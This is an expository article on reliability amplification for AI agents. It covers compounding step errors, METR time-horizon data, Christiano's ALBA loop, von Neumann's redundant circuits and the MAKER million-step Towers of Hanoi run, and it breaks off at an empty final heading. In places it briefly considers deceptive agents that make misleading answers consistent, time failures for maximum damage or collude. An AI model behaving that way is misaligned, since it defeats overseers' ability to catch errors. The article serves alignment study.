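# Reliability amplification: correcting errors in large computations and long deliberations by redundancy

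## Why a process made of many fallible steps tends to fail

Reliability amplification is a proposed way to make AI agents fail less often. An agent here is any system that receives observations and returns actions or answers. Several copies of an agent that usually behaves well, each an independently sampled run, work on the same decision together. If the method works, the group fails far less often than a single copy would. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the field of building AI systems that try to do what their users want), named the method in October 2016. Computer engineers already had a simpler version, in which a machine with unreliable parts computes each result three times and takes the majority.

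Both versions respond to the same difficulty, which is that small chances of error accumulate over a long process.

### The arithmetic of compounding

If each of a process's n steps fails independently with probability ε, and a single failure ruins the result, the process succeeds with probability (1−ε)^n. With ε at 1%, a process of 10 steps fails 9.6% of the time, one of 100 steps fails 63% of the time, and one of 1,000 steps succeeds about 4 times in 100,000. The chance of failure is roughly nε while nε is well below 1, and reaches about 63% when n equals 1/ε. Beyond that point, the chance of success keeps falling exponentially as n grows.

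Solving the formula for n gives n = ln s / ln(1−ε), the length of the longest task that a system can finish with a chosen success rate s. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), a paper on how language models carry out long tasks, derives this relation and concludes that small gains in accuracy per step can make much longer tasks feasible. A system with 99% accuracy per step gets through about 69 steps before its chance of success falls to one half. At 99.9%, it gets through about 693. The improvement looks negligible on a test of single steps, but it makes the feasible task ten times longer. High reliability, however, requires very accurate steps. Finishing 1,000 steps with 99% success requires a failure rate of about one in 100,000 per step.

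Real processes depart from these assumptions. Many errors are recoverable. A compiler usually reports a mistyped variable name within seconds, and the programmer can fix it with no lasting harm to the program. If a process catches and repairs nine failures out of ten, a 1% error rate effectively falls to 0.1%, and 1,000 steps succeed 37% of the time instead of almost never. Errors can also cause further errors. A language model continues from its own earlier output, so one mistake may make the next more likely.

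Tasks also differ in difficulty, so an average success rate can mislead even if the formula holds for each task. Suppose half of all tasks have a failure rate of 0.1% per step and the other half have a rate of 3%. Over 100 steps, the average success rate is about 48%. If all tasks had the same failure rate per step, the success rate over 200 steps would be the square of 48%, or 23%. It is actually 41%, because nearly all the successes at that length come from the easy tasks.

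### A check against measured agents

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, publishes figures that allow a rough check. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports each agent's 50% time horizon, which is the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time. Task length is measured by how long a human expert needs. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the agent should succeed four times in five. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR leaves out work that anyone could trivially split into separate pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new problems and an early failure can spoil what follows.

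The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that the simplest form of the compounding formula explains METR's results. He hypothesized that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of the time a human would need for the task. This is called a constant hazard rate in survival analysis, the statistical study of how long things last before they fail. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, so the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life under this hypothesis, and doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. The hypothesis also implies that any agent's 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32, of its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data Ord used, METR had estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered that close enough given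 the noise.

Later models fitted a constant hazard rate less well. METR's announcement for Claude Opus 4.5, reproduced in the discussion thread *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*, put the 80% horizon at 27 minutes, or 0.09 times the 50% horizon. A constant hazard rate with the same half-life would have given an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, and a failure rate of 6% instead of 20% at 27 minutes. So the model failed on short tasks much more often than its record on long ones would suggest.

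A single ratio is limited evidence. The 95% confidence interval for that 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used a larger set of tasks and raised the estimate from 289 to 320 minutes, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks in that set lasting eight hours or more. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) adds that the 80% horizon is not fully independent of the 50% horizon, because both come from a single fitted curve with two parameters.

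The curve itself had a fault. As METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains, a mistake in the fitting procedure had made every curve slightly too shallow, which generally pushed the 80% horizons down. The low ratio outlived the correction, though. Claude Opus 4.6 came out at 11 hours 59 minutes for 50%, and METR's adjusted figures imply about 1 hour 10 minutes for 80%, a ratio of 0.10. METR then tried an experiment on the data, counting every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. The 50% horizon fell to 9 hours and the 80% horizon rose to more than 2 hours, so the ratio more than doubled. A few lapses on very easy tasks, which the standard curve treats as nearly impossible, therefore account for a good part of the gap. (METR has since tested stronger models, but it warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current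 tasks, so these older models remain the better check.)

Gus Hamilton (2026) tested the constant rate more directly by refitting METR's data with the Weibull distribution, a standard survival curve with a second parameter, k, that lets the hazard change over time. A k of 1 gives Ord's constant rate, and a k below 1 means that the hazard declines as the task goes on. Every model that Hamilton examined had a k below 1. Most leading models were between 0.6 and 0.9, while the human testers were at about 0.37. In response, Ord gave up his hypothesis and wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that the agents probably have no constant hazard rate. They do better than his old model predicted on tasks longer than their 50% horizon and worse on shorter ones. He remained puzzled by Opus 4.5, whose two horizons suggested an unusually low k but whose fitted k looked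 ordinary. The horizons do imply a low k, since their ratio of 0.09 corresponds to a k of about 0.48, whereas a k of 0.6 would give a ratio of 0.15.

It is harder to say why the hazard rate declines, and the answer matters for correcting errors. One explanation, which Hamilton leans towards, is that agents notice mistakes and work round them, and that an agent that has survived the first stretch of a task has probably understood it. The other is that the decline comes from mixing easy and hard tasks, as in the example of the 0.1% and 3% failure rates. Ord had already pointed out in a footnote to his 2025 paper that the average hazard rate could decline even if each task's rate were constant.

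There is good evidence that the mixing is large. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. Its results varied from run to run only on the rest. A statistical reanalysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimated that a task one standard deviation harder than usual for its length is as hard for the models as an ordinary task 4.7 times longer. As a statistician who works with METR pointed out in reply, some of that spread must be error in the human times, because many of them are only estimates. Even so, the GPT-5 result can be interpreted without a statistical model, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that failures occur at random, minute by minute.

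Errors do still compound across steps. The essay *5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks*, which draws on its author's experience at METR, holds that failures at individual steps are definitely part of the explanation, but warns against assuming that the number of steps an agent takes is proportional to the time a human would need. It also suggests that long tasks may demand more judgment, more specialised knowledge or better time management. The product formula is best taken as a baseline that real agents beat when they repair their errors and fall short of when a task is beyond their abilities.

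The baseline is least certain at high reliability. For an agent with a 50% horizon of five hours, a constant hazard rate implies a 99% horizon of a little over 4 minutes, while a Weibull curve with k at 0.6 implies about 16 seconds. METR's logistic curve fits the data about as well as the Weibull, but Ord puts its 99% horizon at twenty times the Weibull's. METR estimates that measuring 99% horizons properly would take some 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. Nobody has such a collection, and the proposal that led to reliability amplification calls for failure rates far below 1%.

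### The training loop in which the problem arose

Christiano encountered the problem of compounding errors while designing ALBA, a method for training AI systems that he published in February 2016. ALBA begins with an overseer whom people trust, such as a human expert, who is too slow and expensive to do all the work. The overseer trains an agent, either by giving it examples to imitate or by scoring its behaviour so that it learns to act in ways the overseer approves of. This step, called distillation, produces an agent that is faster but weaker than the overseer.

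A second step, capability amplification, makes up for the loss. The overseer spends an hour on a hard question and consults copies of the fast agent thousands of times, giving them pieces of the problem and combining their answers. Together, the overseer and the copies should be much more capable than the agent alone, but they use thousands of times as much computation as running it once. Distillation then compresses this system into a new agent that is as fast as the old one and more capable. The cycle repeats with the overseer consulting copies of the new agent.

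DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero improved by a similar alternation. It searched through possible continuations with the help of a neural network, which gave better moves than the network could pick alone, and then trained the network to predict the search's choices. But a game of Go ends with a winner, which provides an outside check on the program's judgment. Christiano wanted a method for questions that have no such check.

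He also wanted every agent in the sequence to be benign as well as capable, meaning that it is not trying to do anything its users would object to, on any input. A benign agent may still be incompetent and add up a column of figures wrongly, but an agent that deliberately puts a flaw into a program is not benign, however well it programs. METR's horizons mostly reflect failures of competence, so they show how errors can build up over a task but are little evidence of how often an agent would fail to be benign.

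The argument that all the agents stay benign is an induction. A benign overseer trains a benign agent. An overseer who consults benign agents forms a benign system with them, and that system trains the next benign agent, and so on for any number of rounds. If each step were certain to hold, the number of rounds would not matter.

Now suppose that each agent is benign only with high probability. Suppose also that the overseer makes just ten calls per round, that any bad call spoils the result, and that distillation passes the system's failure rate on unchanged to the next agent. The answer after r rounds then depends on 10^r calls to the original agent, all of which must be good. If each of those calls fails with probability one in a million, the system performs as follows.

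| Rounds | Calls to the original agent behind one answer | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 10 | 0.001% |
| 2 | 100 | 0.01% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 5 | 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 7 | 10,000,000 | 99.995% |

With a thousand calls per round, which is nearer to what Christiano had in mind, two rounds are enough to reach 63%.

The weakest assumption here is that any bad call spoils the result, since an overseer will catch some bad answers. But to hold the failure rate steady with ten calls per round, the overseer has to neutralise nine bad answers in ten, and with a thousand calls, 999 in a thousand. That is hard when the bad answers may come from an agent that is trying to mislead. Honest mistakes in one part of a problem often conflict with the other parts, which makes them easier to notice, but a deceptive agent would try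 to make its answers consistent with the rest.

When Christiano restated the general strategy in March 2017, he noted that an agent may be benign only with high probability and that the probability of error may grow exponentially over successive rounds. In that case, he wrote, the induction needs a stronger guarantee from the amplification step.

Christiano had proposed reliability amplification as a fix five months earlier, in October 2016. It uses several copies of an agent that fails with some small probability to build a system that fails with a much smaller probability. Including this step in each round of training can reduce the failures that capability amplification multiplies before the next round begins, provided that the step doesn't reduce ability by more than the round increases it. Christiano added a voting scheme of this kind to his code for ALBA, just before the capability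 amplification step, and moved one entry in his notes on the code from the problems that "will fail" to those that need improvement.

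## How redundant computation makes unreliable parts reliable

The voting step that Christiano added to his code is easiest to analyse in a computer, where every result is either right or wrong. In triple modular redundancy, three copies of a component compute the same bit, and a voter outputs the majority value. Suppose each copy is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, and the voter never fails. Exactly two copies are wrong with probability 3ε²(1−ε), and all three with probability ε³, so the output is wrong with probability 3ε²−2ε³, which is about 0.03% when ε is 1%.

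Three of these trios can feed another voter. The final output is then wrong about 3 times in 10 million, because at least four copies must fail, two in each of two trios. A single vote among all nine copies would be wrong about 1 time in 80 million, because five copies would have to fail.

For any odd number n of copies, the vote is wrong when more than half of the copies are wrong. If ε is below one half, each pattern in which most copies are wrong has a probability of at most (ε(1−ε))^(n/2). There are 2^(n−1) such patterns, so the chance of a wrong vote is at most ½(4ε(1−ε))^(n/2). Since 4ε(1−ε) is then less than 1, the chance of error falls exponentially as n grows.

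Computer scientists apply this bound to randomised algorithms, which make some of their choices by tossing coins and can give a wrong answer on any run. If an algorithm answers a yes-or-no question correctly two times in three, whatever the input, the bound guarantees that the majority answer from 223 runs is wrong less than once in a million. An algorithm that is right only 51% of the time needs about 65,600 runs for the same guarantee, because the number of runs grows with the inverse square of the margin over one half. Voting does not help an algorithm that is right exactly half the time, and it makes one that is usually wrong even less accurate. Fresh coin tosses make the runs independent. Repeating a program with an ordinary bug does not help, because it gives the same wrong answer every time.

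### Why the copies have to vote along the way

The simplest approach, running a long computation three times and voting on the final answers, fails when each run is almost sure to contain an error. In the earlier example of 1,000 steps, each with a 1% error rate, only about 4 runs in 100,000 are error-free. A vote among three runs needs two error-free ones, which happens about 6 times in a billion, so voting makes a correct result several thousand times less likely than a single run.

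Alternatively, the copies can stop at intervals, compare results, and all continue from the majority result. With a perfect voter, the 1,000 steps go as follows.

| Arrangement | Chance that the result is right |
|---|---|
| One run, no voting | 0.004% |
| Three copies, one vote at the end | 0.0000006% |
| Three copies, a vote every 100 steps | 0.0007% |
| Three copies, a vote every 10 steps | 7.4% |
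| Three copies, a vote at every step | 74% |

All the arrangements with three copies do the same amount of computing, apart from the votes, but they differ in how much error builds up before each vote. The typical copy is still correct after one step but has gone wrong by step 100, so a vote taken then makes a correct result less likely. Nine copies in nested trios, voting at every step, would finish correctly 99.97% of the time.

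Adding runs is a poor substitute for voting earlier in the computation. If the final answer is yes or no, a run with an error is still right about half the time by chance, and each run overall is right about 50.002% of the time. It takes billions of such runs before their majority is trustworthy. Voting works better if there are many possible answers and the runs with errors scatter among them, because two matching answers then probably come from error-free runs. But it would take about 46,000 runs to expect two error-free ones, and the method fails if two runs make the same mistake.

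Resetting the outvoted copies is as important as voting. If one of three copies goes wrong at some step and continues from its own bad result, it will probably vote wrongly at every later step. That leaves two working copies, and a fault in either one leaves the group without a working majority. If every copy instead continues from the majority result after each vote, a fault affects only one vote.

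The same holds for information that the computer only stores. Von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, considered a memory loop that re-sends a pulse to itself and flips it by mistake with probability ε in each cycle. Each cycle multiplies the gap between one half and the chance that the memory is right by 1−2ε. With ε at 1%, the memory is right 57% of the time after 100 cycles, and after 500 it is no better than a coin toss. Von Neumann called such an output irrelevant rather than incorrect, because it no longer depends on the input. Gács (1986) concluded more generally that information stored during a computation decays and that the computer must actively maintain it.

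### Voters that fail

Voting at every step takes many voters, and real voters can fail like any other component. Von Neumann addressed this problem in lectures at the California Institute of Technology in January 1952, published in 1956. According to *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (2025), he had guessed that a solution must exist because animal brains reliably carry out long chains of computation with noisy parts.

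His basic component was the majority gate, which has three inputs and outputs the value that most of them carry. Let the gate fail with probability η, in which case it outputs the opposite value. Suppose that all three inputs should carry the same bit and that each is wrong independently with probability x. Most of the inputs are then wrong with probability 3x²−2x³, which we can call θ. The output is wrong if the inputs mislead a working gate, with probability (1−η)θ, or if the inputs are right and the gate fails, with probability η(1−θ). The error rate after the gate is therefore

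x′ = η + (1−2η)(3x²−2x³).

When the outputs of such gates feed into more gates of the same kind, the calculation repeats with x′ in place of x. If η is 1%, an error rate of 30% falls to 22%, 13%, 5.7%, 1.9% and 1.1% over five stages, then settles at 1.03%. If η is 20%, an error rate of 1% rises to 20%, 26%, 30% and 33% over four stages and keeps rising towards 50%, where the output carries no information.

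The boundary between these two outcomes lies at η = 1/6. To see why, take an error rate just below one half. A perfect vote among three increases the distance from one half by a factor of 3/2. The gate's own failures shrink it by a factor of 1−2η. The vote gains more than the failures lose only if 1−2η is greater than 2/3, which means that η is less than 1/6. Solving x′ = x gives the same answer. One solution is always x = ½, and the others are

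x = ½(1 ± √((1−6η)/(1−2η))),

which are real numbers different from one half only when η is under 1/6. The smaller one is the stable error rate, and any starting rate below one half ends up there. It is 10.7% for gates that fail 8% of the time and 31% for gates that fail 15% of the time.

The stable rate is always above η, because a single gate produces the final output, and the answer is wrong whenever that gate alone fails, however much redundancy comes before it. Engineers often accept this limit because a majority gate is far simpler than the machines whose outputs it compares, and so less likely to fail. The computer that guided the Saturn rockets had three voters at each stage, one for each copy of the next stage, so that the failure of one voter would not make the computer fail.

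In this branch of theory, "reliable" means only that the error rate stays below some fixed number under one half, however large the computation. That is enough if someone can repeat the whole computation and count the answers without error. *Reliable computation from contextual correlations* (2017) points out that the majority answer's error rate then falls exponentially with the number of repetitions.

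### Von Neumann's construction

The recursion applies to inputs that should agree, but a computing gate combines different signals. In the worst case, an error on any one of its three inputs makes its output wrong, so the error rate can rise from x to η + 3x. A reliable network therefore has to alternate computation, which accumulates errors, with voting, which removes them. *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023) identifies this alternation as the hallmark of von Neumann's approach and of the work that followed it.

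In his first design, von Neumann built three copies of everything that came before each gate, took a majority vote on their outputs, and passed the results to the gate. The error rate holds steady if voting removes as many errors as computing adds. He calculated that this is possible if gates fail less than 0.73% of the time, and that a gate failure rate of 0.41% keeps the error rate at 2%. But each level of the circuit needs three copies of all the levels before it, so a computation 160 steps deep needs about 3^160 gates, which he noted is somewhat more than the supposed number of electrons in the universe.

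His second design, which he called multiplexing, avoids this explosion by sending every message along many wires at once. The designer draws an ordinary circuit as though its gates were perfect, then replaces each wire with a bundle of N wires that are all meant to carry the same bit. A bundle counts as a 1 if at least 93% of its wires are on and as a 0 if at most 7% are. Anything in between is a malfunction. Von Neumann found that a margin of 7% worked best.

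Von Neumann replaced each gate with N gates of the same kind, each taking one wire from every incoming bundle. The outputs form a new bundle with roughly the right value, but its errors can be the sum of the errors in the incoming bundles. In his example with majority gates and bundles of five wires, two bundles have four wires on and the third has none. The output may then have only three wires on, so it has two wrong wires where each of the first two bundles had one. A few more stages like this would push the bundle into the undecided zone.

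A restoring stage therefore follows every computing stage. It splits each wire in the bundle into three branches, shuffles the branches, and feeds them in threes to N majority gates. If a fraction α of the incoming wires is on, about 3α²−2α³ of the outgoing wires are on. Ignoring gate failures, a bundle with 20% of its wires wrong comes out with 10.4% wrong.

The shuffle matters because the three branches of one wire always agree. Without it, each gate would take a majority vote among three copies of the same signal and correct nothing. In a network with feedback, the same faulty signal would also keep returning to the same gate, so the error would persist. Von Neumann thought it plausible that most complicated rearrangements would mix the wires well enough, but he did not construct one in his main analysis.

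For the detailed statistics, von Neumann switched to a gate with two inputs, now called NAND, which is off only when both inputs are on. Circuit designers can build any logical function out of NAND gates. Two layers of them restore a bundle by changing the fraction of its lines that are on from α to 2α²−α⁴, so 7% becomes about 1% and 93% becomes about 98%. With N lines in each bundle, each gate of the original circuit becomes 3N gates, N to compute and 2N to restore.

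The scheme works for gates that fail less than 1.07% of the time. Above that rate, the risk of malfunction stays above a fixed level no matter how large the bundles are. Von Neumann calculated how often one multiplexed gate malfunctions when it is built from gates that fail 0.5% of the time. The figures below come from a modern edition of his lectures, which slightly corrects his arithmetic.

| Wires in a bundle | Chance that one multiplexed gate malfunctions |
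|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.0% |
| 2,000 | 0.31% |
| 5,000 | 6 in a million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10 billion |
| 20,000 | 9 in 10^19 |

Von Neumann applied his results to a machine with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each operating every five microseconds, that was meant to run for eight hours between errors. It would perform 1.4 × 10^13 operations in that time, which requires bundles of about 14,000 wires. Making the bundles a quarter larger would make the machine 1,600 times more reliable. He concluded that multiplexing was impractical with the components of his day, but not obviously impractical with the much smaller components of a nervous system.

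Multiplexing also removes the limit that the last gate places on reliability, because the answer is the state of a whole bundle and no single gate decides it. The designer can make the chance of a wrong answer as small as they like, provided that whoever reads the bundle can tell a mostly-on bundle from a mostly-off one.

### The price in gates

The table shows why redundancy per gate can grow slowly as computations get longer. The chance of a malfunction falls exponentially with the bundle size N. For a circuit of L gates to fail with probability at most δ, each multiplexed gate needs a malfunction rate of about δ/L, so N has to grow only in proportion to log(L/δ). Each original gate is replaced by 3N gates, so for a fixed δ the total is of the order of L log L. If δ is one in a thousand, going from a thousand gates to a million increases the redundancy per gate by only about half, and the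 percentage increase is smaller when δ is smaller.

Dobrushin and Ortyukov proved that a logarithmic factor of redundancy is enough for every Boolean function, a rule that turns a string of bits into a single bit. In 1977 they also claimed that some functions need that much. Their example was parity, which is 1 when the input has an odd number of 1s. In *On a Lower Bound for the Redundancy of Reliable Networks*, Pippenger, Stamoulis and Tsitsiklis (1991) identified two questionable arguments in their proof of that claim and published what they believed to be the first correct proof.

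Parity is hard to compute reliably because changing any single bit reverses the answer. The proof treats part of each gate's failure rate as noise on the wires that lead into it, so that each wire flips its bit with some probability, say 1%. If an input bit enters the circuit on m wires, all of them are wrong with probability 0.01^m, and the circuit then cannot recover the bit. With a million input bits on three wires each, these errors alone would make the answer wrong at least 43% of the time. To keep the error rate steady, each bit needs another wire every time the number of bits grows a hundredfold. The number of wires per bit therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of bits, and more wires require more gates.

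*Lower bounds for the complexity of reliable Boolean circuits with noisy gates* (Gács and Gál, 1994) extended the result to any function with high sensitivity. A function has sensitivity s if some input has s bits that would each change the answer if flipped alone. Computing such a function reliably takes at least on the order of s log s gates.

*On Networks of Noisy Gates* (Pippenger, 1985) showed that for "almost all" Boolean functions, in a certain sense, a circuit of noisy gates needs only a constant factor more gates than a circuit of perfect ones. This is compatible with the lower bound because a typical function of n bits needs around 2^n/n gates even when they are perfect, and n log n is negligible beside that. The logarithmic factor is a worst case, which applies to functions like parity that need few gates and are sensitive to every input.

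Correction also takes time, since the correcting stages lengthen the path from input to output. For three-input gates that fail once in a thousand operations, Hajek and Weller (1991), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, report that a design can work with about 31% of its stages doing correction. The best lower bound they cite is 0.2%, so the fraction of stages needed for correction was uncertain by a factor of more than 100.

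### How much noise is too much

Von Neumann's calculation showed that three-input majority gates cannot hold a stable error rate if they fail one time in six or more. Hajek and Weller proved that no other three-input gate can either, at least in formulas, which are circuits where each gate's output goes to only one other gate.

Hajek and Weller's argument depends on how well noisy gates can preserve a single bit. A formula made of three-input gates has at most 3^(L−1) places for inputs within its last L−1 layers. If the function depends on more bits than that, at least one bit must pass through L or more gates on its way to the output. They showed that when η, the probability that a gate errs, is at least 1/6, no three-input gate preserves a bit better than a majority gate, and even with majority gates the error rate drifts to one half as L grows. For η below 1/6, they gave a construction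 that computes any function by placing layers of majority gates between the computing gates, so 1/6 is the exact limit for these formulas.

Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, found the exact limit for formulas whose gates have any odd number k of inputs:

β = 1/2 − 2^(k−2) / (k·C(k−1, (k−1)/2)),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The formula expresses the same balance as before, between the amount by which a vote among k inputs increases a small margin and the amount that the gate's noise takes away. It gives 16.7% for three inputs, 23.3% for five and 27.1% for seven, and approaches 50% as k grows. For gates with two inputs, *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates* (2007) established a limit of (3−√7)/4, or about 8.9%.

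Ordinary circuits can send one gate's output to several others, and their limits are less certain. Evans and Schulman earlier proved that reliable computation is impossible in any circuit of k-input gates if η is at least 1/2 − 1/(2√k), which is 21.1% for three inputs. Since every formula is also a circuit, these results put the limit for three-input circuits between 16.7% and 21.1%.

The exact limits also depend on every gate failing with the same known probability. Hajek and Weller call such gates "reliably unreliable". Their construction brings the signals to a known error rate and relies on computing gates that work at that rate. If η is only an upper bound, and some gates may fail less often, they could show only that the limit for three-input formulas lies between 8.4% and 16.7%. Unger (2010) showed that making some gates less noisy can make reliable computation impossible. The exact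 limits therefore may not hold for components whose failure rates are not known exactly, though designs with a wide safety margin avoid this problem.

### What the theorems assume

All of these results concern gates that have one correct output for each input. Working copies of a gate therefore produce identical outputs, and a voter can find the right value just by comparing bits. But three good answers to an open question might all be different, so such a voter would find no majority.

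The theorems also assume that faults are independent. Von Neumann described a more realistic assumption, in which malfunctions depend on one another and on the state of the network, but used the simpler one in his calculations. Majority voting can't correct an error that most of the copies share. A component working against its users might also time its failures to do the most damage, whereas the gates in these theorems fail at random.

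Each component must also be right more often than not on every input it receives, not just on average across inputs. On the METR tasks that GPT-5 failed every time, a majority vote among its runs would have failed too.

Finally, the machine must be able to copy the state of the computation exactly. In von Neumann's networks, wires can split freely, and every branch carries the full signal without error. The state at any step is a string of bits that contains everything the next step needs. A copy of the computation that loses a vote can therefore replace its string with the winning one and continue as though it had never failed.

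## Voting at every step of a long chain of language-model calls

Some tasks for language models, such as the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, nearly meet the conditions of the classical theory. The puzzle starts with a stack of disks on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without placing any disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^D − 1 moves for D disks. A fixed strategy gives exactly one right move in every position, and a short list of numbers describes each position completely. Copies of a model can therefore vote by comparing their answers exactly, and all of them can continue from the position that wins the vote.

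Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the puzzle this way with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier experiments, leading models tried to write the whole solution in a single reply, and their success rate fell to zero beyond five or six disks. Meyerson and colleagues' system, MAKER, instead made several separate calls to a model for every move. Each call contained the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, but none of the earlier history. The model returned the next move and the resulting position, and the answer that won the vote went into the calls for the next step.

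### The first answer to lead by k votes

At each step, MAKER samples replies until one answer has k more votes than any other, so the number of replies can vary between steps. Two replies count as the same answer only if both the move and the resulting position match.

To see how reliable this is, suppose that each reply is right with probability p and that all wrong replies agree with each other, which is the worst case. The right answer's lead starts at zero, rises by one with each right vote and falls by one with each wrong vote. The step ends when the lead reaches k or −k. Any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins contains k more right votes than wrong ones. Swapping the right and wrong votes gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, and the original is more probable than the swapped version by a factor of (p/(1−p))^k, whatever its length. Every win pairs with a loss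 in this way, so the odds in favour of the right answer are (p/(1−p))^k to one. The step therefore comes out right with probability

1 / (1 + ((1−p)/p)^k).

The lead grows by 2p−1 per vote on average, so a step takes about k/(2p−1) votes. If replies are right 99% of the time, the figures for the 20-disk puzzle are as follows.

| Lead required (k) | Chance of error per step | Average votes per step | Chance of a perfect solution |
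|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | 2.04 | practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 3.06 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 4.08 | 99% |
| 5 | 1 in 9.5 billion | 5.10 | 99.99% |

A fixed vote among nine copies is about as reliable as requiring a lead of four votes, but it uses more than twice as many calls. The lead rule uses fewer because it stops as soon as one answer is far enough ahead, so only contested steps need extra calls. Meyerson and colleagues based it on the sequential probability ratio test, which needs the fewest samples on average to choose between two hypotheses at given error rates.

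A chain of n steps fails with probability at most δ if the winning answer at each step leads by about ln(n/δ) / ln(p/(1−p)) votes, where p is the probability that a single call is correct. Each extra vote of lead divides the chance of error per step by roughly p/(1−p), so the required lead grows with the logarithm of n, as the size of von Neumann's bundles does. At 99% accuracy, one more vote of lead allows a chain 99 times longer with the same overall reliability. The total number of calls therefore grows in proportion to n log n.

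The calculation also explains why MAKER makes a separate call for each move. If one call covers m moves, its reply is entirely right with probability p^m. Meyerson and colleagues took its strongest rival to be one particular reply with a single error, which has probability (1−p)p^(m−1). The odds between these two are still p to 1−p, so the same lead gives the same reliability for each group of moves. But only a fraction p^(m−1) of replies match either candidate, and the rest cost money without helping to decide the vote. At 99% accuracy per move, this raises the cost by 9% with 10 moves per call, by a factor of 2.7 with 100, and by a factor of about 23,000 with 1,000. Because there are fewer rounds of voting, a slightly smaller lead may be enough, but this offsets little of the increase. Accuracy per move may also fall as replies get longer, which the calculation ignores.

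### The million-step run

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues estimated the error rates of several models on a random sample of steps. This was easy because the strategy fixes the right answer to every step in advance. A solution costs roughly the number of steps times the price of a call times k/(2p−1), so a cheap model with a modest error rate can solve the task for less than a more accurate but expensive one. Among the proprietary models, OpenAI's o3-mini made the fewest errors, but the smaller gpt-4.1-mini had by far the lowest projected cost. An open model, gpt-oss-20B, looked cheaper still, but its hosting service was less dependable, which matters over millions of calls. Error rates per step stayed about the same as the number of disks increased.

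The experiment used gpt-4.1-mini and aimed for a 95% chance of a perfect solution, which required a lead of three votes. The first reply at each step used the model's most likely output, and later replies had a little randomness. The system discarded and resampled any reply that had a formatting fault or was longer than 750 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

The run finished without an error. The number of undecided steps fell exponentially after the first three rounds of votes, so those rounds accounted for almost all of the cost. A simpler rule that accepts the first answer to receive three votes would also have solved the puzzle.

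Step 10,241 needed 18 rounds, far more than any other. The right move was to take disk 2 from the third peg and put it on disk 13. In the wrong replies that Meyerson and colleagues print, the model read the list for the third peg from the wrong end, took disk 14 to be on top, and moved disk 13 to that peg. These replies agreed on the wrong move but wrote the resulting position differently, so the exact matching rule split their votes between two candidates, which helped the right answer. Further samples confirmed that the right answer's lead kept growing.

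That step raises the question of how often the copies share an error. In a preliminary check, Meyerson and colleagues ran gpt-4.1-mini twice on the same 10,000 random steps and found no step with an error in both runs. Shared errors therefore can't affect a large fraction of steps, but the check could easily have missed rare ones. The sample covered about 1% of the puzzle's million steps, so if 50 of those steps were unusually hard, the sample had a 60% chance of including none of them.

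The full run gave a better test. If errors had been independent and equally likely at every step, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two steps. The researchers found many more such steps when they counted replies of up to 2,048 tokens and used a program to repair formatting mistakes. Discarding the long and misformatted replies removed some of the excess. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones, but they were too rare to affect the average much. The filter therefore helped mainly by reducing shared errors.

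### What made the puzzle easy to decompose

The strategy in the prompt had two rules. If the last move did not involve disk 1, move disk 1 one peg clockwise. Otherwise, make the only legal move that uses another disk. Each call only had to apply one of these rules and write out the new position. The model did not have to find the strategy, decide how to divide the task, or choose between several good moves.

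A short program also solves the puzzle in a moment. Meyerson and colleagues reply that they wanted to measure how reliably models can carry out a very long set of instructions, rather than to solve the puzzle. The run is good evidence on that question, but weaker evidence about useful work, since people can usually write ordinary software for a task they can specify this completely. A single perfect run also cannot confirm the projected 95% success rate, because a system with a 50% success rate would produce a perfect run half the time.

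In a preliminary extension, Meyerson and colleagues had the model divide the task as well. Some agents split a multiplication into two simpler problems and a rule for combining the results, and others voted on which of several proposed splits to use. The agents repeated this until the pieces were small enough to solve directly. With gpt-4.1-mini and enough votes, the system solved every multiplication of two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. The voters chose from a list of candidates, so the proposed splits did not have to match word for word, although the final product still had only one right value.

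Meyerson and colleagues also suggest that dividing work this finely could make AI systems safer, because each call sees little of the task and people can audit its output more easily. They add that running several agents independently on each step would make it harder for the agents to collude. The experiment doesn't test these safety claims, because its errors were lapses of competence and a call that can only move a disk has no opportunity to do harm.

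### Steps that most copies get wrong

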